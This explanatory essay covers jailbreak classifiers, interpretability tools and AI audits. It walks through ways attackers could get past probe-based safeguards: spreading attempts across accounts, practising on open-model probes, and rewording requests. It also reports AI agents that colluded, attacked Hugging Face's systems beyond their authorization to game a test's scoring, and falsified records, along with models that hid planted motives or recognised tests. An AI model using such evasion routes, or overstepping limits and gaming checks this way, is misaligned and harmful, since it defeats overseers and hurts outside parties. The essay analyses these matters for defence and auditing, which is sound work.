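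Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks on the older filters to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

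### Stored attacks

The tests with live attackers measured the whole system. To find out what the probe contributed, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with a probe on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the stored attacks, almost matching the Haiku classifier. Averaging their scores worked much better than using either one. Combining two language models helped less because they tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe's mistakes were more independent. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

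Nobody can revise a stored attack after it fails, so these results are little evidence of how the probe would fare against someone trying to defeat it. Anthropic's researchers have expressed different views on this. The company's summary says probes are harder to fool because an attacker can trick Claude's output much more easily than its internal representations. That is plausible, because Claude has to represent what a request is about before it can answer it usefully. But Cunningham and colleagues had warned in the 2025 study that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model being attacked. The same text that manipulates Claude also determines the activations the probe reads.

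The live tests can't settle this because the attackers faced the probe and the classifier together. They suggest that the combination is hard to beat by hand.

### Automated attacks

Human effort is becoming a less useful measure of security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of outperforming the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. It wanted to prepare for state-sponsored teams and other attackers more sophisticated than its testers.

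In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated red-teaming system had outperformed the human participants in bounties for attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. The bounties had run from April 20 to September 11. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

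In the announcement, Anthropic does not specify how much access its automated system had. If the system could read the classifiers' scores or query them without limit, an outsider with the same software but less access would do worse. The system beat the best human on each question, but not necessarily with one strategy that worked on all eight. Even so, the result makes "no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours" less reassuring than it was in January. Anthropic can use what its system finds to retrain its classifiers before anyone else discovers the same weaknesses.

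### What a blocked attacker learns

A blocked request still gives an attacker some information. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request, the customer's software receives a response that includes a policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and a short explanation. The block can come before Claude writes anything or partway through the answer. Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, so the attacker can also tell whether a classifier stopped the request or Claude declined it.

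Honest developers need these details to handle a refusal, for instance by sending the request to another model. But the response contains no score and nothing about the probe's direction or which activations triggered it.

Not seeing the score greatly hinders an attacker who revises an attack step by step. In the example with a refusal threshold of 0, suppose that one attempt has a final score of 3 and the next has 1.2. An attacker who sees only text gets two identical refusals, and so can't tell that the change helped and is worth taking further. Google's experiment gives some support for this, because its attacking model gained nothing from learning only whether each attempt had passed.

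The closest thing to a test of disclosure was red-teaming by the US and British governments. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave the testers classifier scores, details of the safeguards' design, and models without safeguards. Anthropic found that the scores helped the testers find weaknesses faster and that the design documents kept them from "searching blindly". The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of patching them.

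These testers were also experts who worked with Anthropic over a long period, so the scores don't fully explain their success. Still, Anthropic reports that its safeguards were easier to break once people could see how they worked, even though it has an interest in making them look robust.

### Should the defence survive disclosure?

Security engineers generally distrust defences that depend on a secret design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Designers who follow this principle can publish a system for others to check, and a leak of the design does no harm.

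Anthropic partly follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Cunningham and colleagues published the training rule, the 16-token window and the weights for combining the two scores. The probe's learned parameters, its threshold and Claude's activations remain private, and one could regard these as the key. Anthropic now discloses less about its current protections, and it removes some details from its public safety plans so that attackers don't see them.

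A probe is a weaker secret than a cipher key, though. A cipher's owner can replace a leaked key with a new random one, but retraining a probe on similar examples will probably produce a similar direction, because the direction depends on the model and the training examples. Anyone with Claude's weights could find a direction of their own without seeing Anthropic's, so the probe's secrecy depends on the security of the weights. A wrong guess at a good key also reveals nothing about the right one, whereas an attacker who gets past a probe by luck learns a wording that works and can try variations on it.

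When an attacker sees only text, secrecy mainly slows the attacker's search, which is valuable if Anthropic uses the extra time to notice the attacker.

### Practice on open models

An attacker could try to avoid detection by practising on an open-weight model. The published method is detailed enough for a competent programmer to train a similar probe on such a model and see its scores. The probe's direction would be useless without Claude's activations, but a prompt's wording is easier to transfer because anyone can send the same text to both models.

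It is unclear how often this would work. The practice probe would differ from Anthropic's in its model and training data, and the attacker would also have to get past the Haiku classifier if the real probe escalated the exchange. The stored attacks in the 2025 study offer little guidance because they came from people who had attacked other Claude models without knowing about the probe, so none of them had practised against one.

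Attackers may only need to practice against the probe, though, because an attack that the probe lets through never reaches the Haiku classifier. Cunningham and colleagues warned of this weakness in the 2025 study.

### Repeated attempts and banned accounts

An attacker who practises makes fewer attempts on Claude but still has to make some, and Anthropic can count the refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues totalled the red-teaming queries, they included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which is 100 times the rate in ordinary traffic.

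A company can ban an account with a record of refusals, but it needs to check first, because a biologist doing legitimate research may also be refused. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers for this reason. Red-teamers have permission to attack, so they can continue after hundreds of refusals, whereas a real attacker might have to keep opening new accounts.

Attempts also cost money. Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. It does not charge for some other blocked requests, such as those about cybersecurity, if Claude has not begun to answer. Blocked requests also count towards a customer's rate limit.

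Defenders also have time to detect an attack, at least when the attacker wants help with weapons. Anthropic assumes in its 2025 safeguards report that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak would have to keep working for that long. The company also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations and pays outside firms to watch for jailbreaks on forums and black markets.

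Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes, although testing and deployment may take days. In an experiment on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, retraining on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That could still leave a determined person dozens of days a year, and someone who needed only a few answers could get them in one of those periods.

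Attackers can avoid standing out by spreading their attempts over many accounts so that each account gets few refusals. To catch them, Anthropic would have to connect accounts that look unrelated. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have a system that investigates patterns across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

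## Natural language autoencoders for Claude and for open models

A probe measures only the property it was trained to detect. An investigator who does not yet know what is wrong with a model needs a broader tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a few sentences of English. Anthropic had used it to audit Claude. Anyone can read how the method works, but using it on a model requires that model's activations. Here, defenders use the descriptions to check a model for hidden problems, and attackers use them to get around its safeguards.

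### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models built from the target, the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy of the target. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the vector for an ordinary word would go, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor estimates the activation from those passages alone. It is a copy of the target that stops at the layer under study, followed by a learned linear formula that converts its last activation into the estimate.

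Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose that predicting the mean activation every time gives an average error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's predictions give 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7, where a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

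Plain copies of the target wrote nonsense at first, because language models don't normally receive an internal activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text, focusing on what a model would need to track to predict the next word. They then trained both modules on pairs of summaries and activations, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

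The two modules then train together without any summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it picks discrete words, and the error can't be backpropagated through them. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. A penalty for drifting from the style of the summaries keeps the text readable. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

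### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

This objective does not reward descriptions for being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

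The descriptions contain some invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Presumably, the reconstruction depended on the subject, Korean dynastic history, and the wrong title did it little harm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

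*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audited an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model. The audit replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test is insensitive, so the true share may be several times higher, but the reconstruction clearly depended much more on the gist of the text than on its details. Many of the details were missing from the activation itself, so no verbalizer could have read them from it.

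Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code in which the verbalizer wrote something false and the reconstructor relied on it, as if "baker" had come to mean that the character was a butcher. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of the false wording.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the Claude NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or punctuation, but weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found, because translating a wrong word into French preserves its wrong meaning.

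Anthropic's researchers look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Broad claims and repeated claims did turn out to be true more often, which gives both habits some support. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. There is no equivalent text for checking claims about what the model is planning or suspecting.

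Researchers can still test whether the description matters to the model's behaviour by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another test, they edited a description so that it described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded, and Opus 4.6 chose odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely represented the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way.

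### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs on Opus 4.6 before releasing it, mostly to generate hypotheses that it then checked by other means. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

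In another case, the researchers rigged a software tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features inside a model influence its output, supported this account.

The most important finding concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In one simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined, and in some transcripts its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But one NLA description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

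To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the work, gives these rates:

| Setting | Transcripts with signs of evaluation awareness |
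|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

Opus 4.6 never said it suspected it was being tested in the destructive-coding test. The NLA measure of evaluation awareness exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts tended to lower the measure, although several of the differences were within the noise.

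The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. The measure can also miss clear awareness. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion, and even descriptions taken right next to the voiced suspicion contained no mention of it.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state which registered only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass all these checks. This objection is harder to dismiss because the grader's rules counted descriptions such as "consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model can recognise a famous benchmark without suspecting a trap. Both are a problem for testers, because in either case the model's activations distinguish tests from real use, but only suspicion suggests that the model may be behaving well for the testers' benefit.

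### A game with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain what Opus 4.6 suspected, so the researchers also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which Anthropic had planted a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why it did so.

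The auditor was a program built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and, depending on the run, use NLAs, sparse autoencoders or a search of the training data. It succeeded only if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, so finding the chocolate was not enough.

Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs won 12–15% of the time, and auditors without them won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for single biases but not the motive that connected them. NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data. They didn't help when auditors could search only the earlier training stage, because a simple query for "reward model" almost immediately found the invented study it contained.

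An auditor that succeeds 13% of the time is still useful if it can try again. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, compared with 26% for an auditor with a 3% success rate. But somebody would then have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

Two design choices favour NLAs. The researchers extended an earlier grading rule to credit evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable because the old rule had undervalued such evidence. They also built the verbalizer from the altered Haiku, so its weights already encoded the invented study. When it described an activation, it may have recalled the study partly from those weights. The result would still hold for Anthropic, which can always build a verbalizer from the model it is auditing, but an auditor who received only activations might do worse.

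### What Anthropic released and who can use it

Anthropic published the NLA training code, an online demonstration, and already-trained NLAs for several open-weight models. A reader's comment on instagraham's forum post *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The release includes no verbalizer, reconstructor or activations for any version of Claude.

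Anthropic could hardly have released Claude's verbalizer while keeping Claude closed, because the verbalizer is a retrained copy of the whole model. Publishing it would release the weights of a working model derived from Claude.

| Person | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes, after training an NLA | Yes |
| A customer of Claude | No | No | Yes |
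| An outside auditor | Only if Anthropic arranges it | Only if Google arranges it | Yes |

Anyone who stole Claude's weights would have the same access to them as Anthropic. A model given a natural language autoencoder could read descriptions of its own activations.

Keeping the method secret would have achieved little, because a researcher named Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design and two others had proposed something similar in 2023. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test of whether people would have gained the knowledge anyway, publication gave attackers only a head start. The finished NLAs save users more work than the published method does, because training one takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the whole process may need too much time and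 computing power for the largest models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between differently trained versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. The released Llama NLA may therefore work on many of the modified versions of Llama that people share online.

Later research has further reduced the need to match a verbalizer to the model it explains. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one shared model to explain activations from several others. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a reader with only 4 billion weights did better on larger models' activations than verbalizers built from those models. A company could publish a small reader like this without publishing its main model. Outsiders would still have no activations from the main model to feed into it, because those stay on the company's servers.

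The open release let Dingeto check Anthropic's method. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that audit on Opus 4.6 without the company's help, so almost all the evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic itself. The 2% figure for Qwen may not hold for a much larger model.

### From audits to monitors

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025).

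One reason is that written reasoning has become less informative. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Developers have less to read when a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at doing this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to explain real misconduct by its models, including attacks on outside computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model represented internally when it acted.

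According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The 2026 paper shows why. An NLA can invent details, and because it reads only one layer, it can miss what is represented at another. In the auditing game, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model behind them. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the secret trigger for a planted behaviour.

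Compute is another obstacle. The NLAs of May 2026 generated about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Monitoring heavy traffic would require an NLA that uses less compute, or one applied to only a few selected activations. A probe can score every token with almost no extra compute, and an NLA could help the probe's designers decide what it should detect.

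### What a hostile user of an open model could learn

An attacker with an open-weight model can run the released NLAs as easily as an auditor can. The auditing game shows that NLA descriptions can expose something a model has learned to conceal, which might include dangerous knowledge as well as bad motives. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for making open models "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity material seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They worked with single neurons rather than NLAs, so it is conjecture that an NLA would reveal the hidden knowledge.

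Even if it did, the attacker would probably learn the topic but not the exact instructions, since Dingeto's audit suggests that specific facts are the least dependable part of a description. This hurts an attacker more than an auditor, because an auditor can start an investigation from a vague sign of a hidden motive, while somebody building a weapon needs exact quantities. An attacker might still learn from the description that the knowledge remains and is worth trying to recover.

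The reconstructor may be more useful to attackers than the verbalizer. It turns an edited sentence into a change in the model's behaviour, so a user can describe the change they want in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues demonstrated this with rhymes and rewards, though the rhyme edit worked only half the time. It is not yet known whether the reconstructor would remove a refusal, and anyone who has downloaded the weights has simpler and better-tested ways to do that.

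Descriptions might also help an attacker prepare attacks on closed models. The attacker could reword a harmful request until the description of an open model's activations no longer mentioned harm, then send the reworded request to Claude. This is speculation too, and the attack would work only if the rewording affected both models in the same way.

Someone who shares a tampered model could present false, reassuring text as the output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and still get a high reconstruction score. In Dingeto's experiments on small models, an adversary who edited descriptions to raise the score avoided about 87% of the score penalty for lying. A probe on an ordinary model then detected the lies no better than chance. When Dingeto trained the model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, the probe ranked lies as more suspicious than true claims 95% of the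 time. Anyone who downloads a suspect model should therefore run the NLA themselves and ignore the supplied descriptions.

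## Outside investigators without access to the model's internals

Google and Anthropic can guard their models with tools that their customers can't turn against them, because only the developer holds the weights. That helps defenders as long as the developer is the one defending. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which ran on its own models, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The defenders included Hugging Face, OpenAI's security staff and the outside researchers who tried to find out why the agents had done it. Those researchers had no more access to the main model's internals than an attacker would have had.

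### The incident and the investigation

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software, and intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they aimed to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

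Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI did not pay them but let them use roughly $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

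The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had locked down the weights by July 23 and stopped all training and inference with the model on July 25, a few days before the first visit.

Nothing published indicates that anyone examined the model's activations. James Henry, who builds activation probes, searched both reports for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none (*Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026). OpenAI describes reviewing chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of runs. It may have looked at activations too and not published the results. The outside investigators could not have examined the research model's activations, because computing them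 requires running the model, which they could not do.

### Relying on what the agents wrote

The investigators depended on OpenAI to choose their evidence. The roughly 285 transcripts they had by their second visit turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a particular agent.

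Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of them. They caught it making errors and being too charitable to the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of what an agent had done. All the cases they noticed were obvious small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

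The evidence about motives is also limited because it relies on the reasons the agents wrote down, and a model's written reasons are not always the ones that drive its behaviour. Sol classified the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 cited getting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 21 cited helping other agents.

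### The argument for white-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's text outputs. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only outputs can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is catching its mistakes.

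White-box access allows stronger tests. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or change its activations directly to provoke failures that no known prompt produces. They can also train the model briefly on harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability the developer tried to remove returns.

Casper and colleagues think that examining a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which text tests do poorly. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor with text access can compare the model's answers to liberals and conservatives, but may miss the questions on which the answers differ. If a classifier couldn't predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike.

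The classifier in this example would be of limited help to the auditor. A capable model will almost certainly register a political view that the user has just stated, so the classifier would usually succeed. That would show that the model had the information, but not whether the information affected its answers. If the classifier failed, the information might still be present in a form that this classifier couldn't detect.

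Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data, code and the results of internal tests. The Hugging Face investigators had some access of this kind, since they received internal records and could interview staff. But for the research model they lacked even black-box access:

| Access | Research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with unedited reasoning | Yes | Yes |
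| New queries | No | Yes |
| Activations or weights | None reported | None reported |
| Inquiry into how training produced the behaviour | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The incident is therefore an imperfect test of their argument. Ordinary queries, without any interpretability tools, would already have helped the investigators a great deal. They could have taken an agent's transcript up to the point where it joined the attack, deleted the messages from other agents, and checked whether the model still chose to join.

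### What activations could have added

Activations are lost once a model has computed them, but the transcripts remain, and the weights are kept in restricted storage. Feeding a transcript back through the model would recreate its activations at each point almost exactly. This would be much safer than letting the agents run again, because the model wouldn't need tools or an internet connection and wouldn't have to write anything.

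The amount of data is manageable if investigators are selective. Suppose each activation has 8,000 numbers of two bytes each. One layer's activations for a million tokens would take up 16 gigabytes, and 1,300 transcripts of that length would take up about 21 terabytes. Keeping only a probe's scores would reduce the total to 2.6 gigabytes. A natural language autoencoder needs too much computing power to run on more than selected moments.

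The activations would have added little on some questions. For example, the transcripts already show that many agents knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Activations would have been more useful for detecting whether agents were hiding anything from people. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but showed only rare, weak signs of intending to deceive humans. They relied on what the agents wrote and on Sol's reading of it, and a probe would have needed neither. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests why that matters, because the audit's tools found signs that the model recognised tests even when it never mentioned being tested.

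Investigators would still have needed to check a probe's results. Suppose 13 of the 1,300 agents meant to deceive people, and a probe caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag about 12 real cases and 64 false ones. About five in six flags would be wrong, but the investigators would have 76 transcripts to study closely instead of 1,300.

With OpenAI's weights, investigators could have used steering to test the model's motives. Henry describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Researchers then steered its activations away from directions associated with that suspicion. Claude voiced suspicion less often, and with some of the directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Steering with random directions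 had neither effect. Even the highest rate of misbehaviour was no worse than its predecessor's, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test had mostly reminded Claude of its principles. Investigators could similarly have weakened the OpenAI model's sense that the other agents were its peers, and measured whether it became less willing to help them.

Investigators can't answer some other questions from activations. If an agent had falsified a record, its activations might show that the model recognised the entry as false, but not what the computer had actually done. They also wouldn't show why OpenAI didn't act sooner. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, that staff linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An investigator needs documents and interviews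 to judge that decision, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope of the investigation.

### Immature tools

The available tools might well have failed on these agents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", and Henry points out that the team's examples, such as large models and long chains of thought, describe this incident well. Google's best probe for Gemini missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and some of OpenAI's agents worked for days. Somebody would also have had to label examples of deception and train a new probe for OpenAI's model.

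Henry favours probes but admits that his own detect whether a concept is present, not what the model intends, and that he hasn't shown they work on agents that know about them. In other research he cites, attackers who had access to a probe or controlled the model's training reduced the probe's detection rate to zero. This matters less in an investigation after the fact. The agents expected a program to read their transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found no attempt to disguise even their chains of thought, so the agents probably didn't try to disguise their activations.

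The tools may be improving quickly. The interpretability company Goodfire claims that most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights can now be understood, though Henry notes that its audits are preliminary. Both models that Goodfire names are open-weight, so outsiders with enough computing power can check the claim. They could also feed OpenAI's transcripts, if they had them, to an open model and read its activations. That would give only indirect evidence about the model that attacked Hugging Face, because the activations would come from a different model.

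### Why developers limit access

The most obvious reason developers withhold access is the risk of theft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that weights are valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states, and that threats can come from inside a company as well as outside. Each additional person with access is someone else attackers could deceive, bribe or hack. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed them to publish only 30 unedited excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. Developers who guard a model's written reasoning that closely will probably guard its activations at least as closely.

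An auditor could also leak knowledge that makes attacks easier, such as the classifier scores that helped government testers find weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards.

Casper and colleagues think developers can manage these risks. An auditor can use hosted access, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. On-site work has a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues also suspect that employees are more likely than auditors to pass tacit knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

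OpenAI had already let the investigators into its offices and shown them unredacted transcripts. They could also have analysed activations on its computers and taken away only the results, so the risk of theft alone doesn't justify keeping activations from them. OpenAI did have a good reason to keep the model switched off in the first weeks, because the model had just attacked another company. That reason applies less to replaying old transcripts through the model, although setting up a secure system to do this would have taken staff away from an urgent investigation.

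Developers also have less respectable reasons for limiting access. Casper and colleagues warn that close scrutiny can expose poor risk management, which may harm a company's reputation or make it legally liable. As long as access is voluntary, auditors also have to worry about being invited back. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from allowing future investigations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

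### Proposals for better access

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and allow deeper investigation of the agents' motives in the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement with OpenAI covered much of what METR wanted to know, including the agents' reasoning and whether they had concealed their actions. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. White-box tools could help answer all three questions, for instance by comparing versions of the model saved during training.

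OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI aims to monitor every model connected to tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. It calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The plan strengthens OpenAI's own oversight but gives outsiders no new access. It will also work less well if future models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

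Anthropic proposes that developers have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. It says evaluators should have "sufficient access to frontier models", which could mean anything from an ordinary account to the weights. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside AI companies.

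A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The reader also called for laws to compel companies that don't grant this access voluntarily.

Working inside a company doesn't by itself give an evaluator white-box access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked in OpenAI's offices but couldn't send any prompts to the research model. To study activations after an incident, an embedded evaluator would need permission to run the stored transcripts through the model. The developer would also have to preserve the exact weights that produced those transcripts.

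## Hosted access to activations without the weights

Investigators like those at OpenAI need to study a model's activations without taking its weights. Hosted activation access lets them do this by sending the host experiments as well as prompts. Ember, a service from the interpretability company Goodfire, offered a menu of labelled controls. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American research service, runs almost any calculation a researcher wants on a model's activations. The defenders are the hosts and the researchers looking for a model's faults, and the attackers are users who want to switch off a model's safeguards or copy its weights.

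### Ember's menu of features

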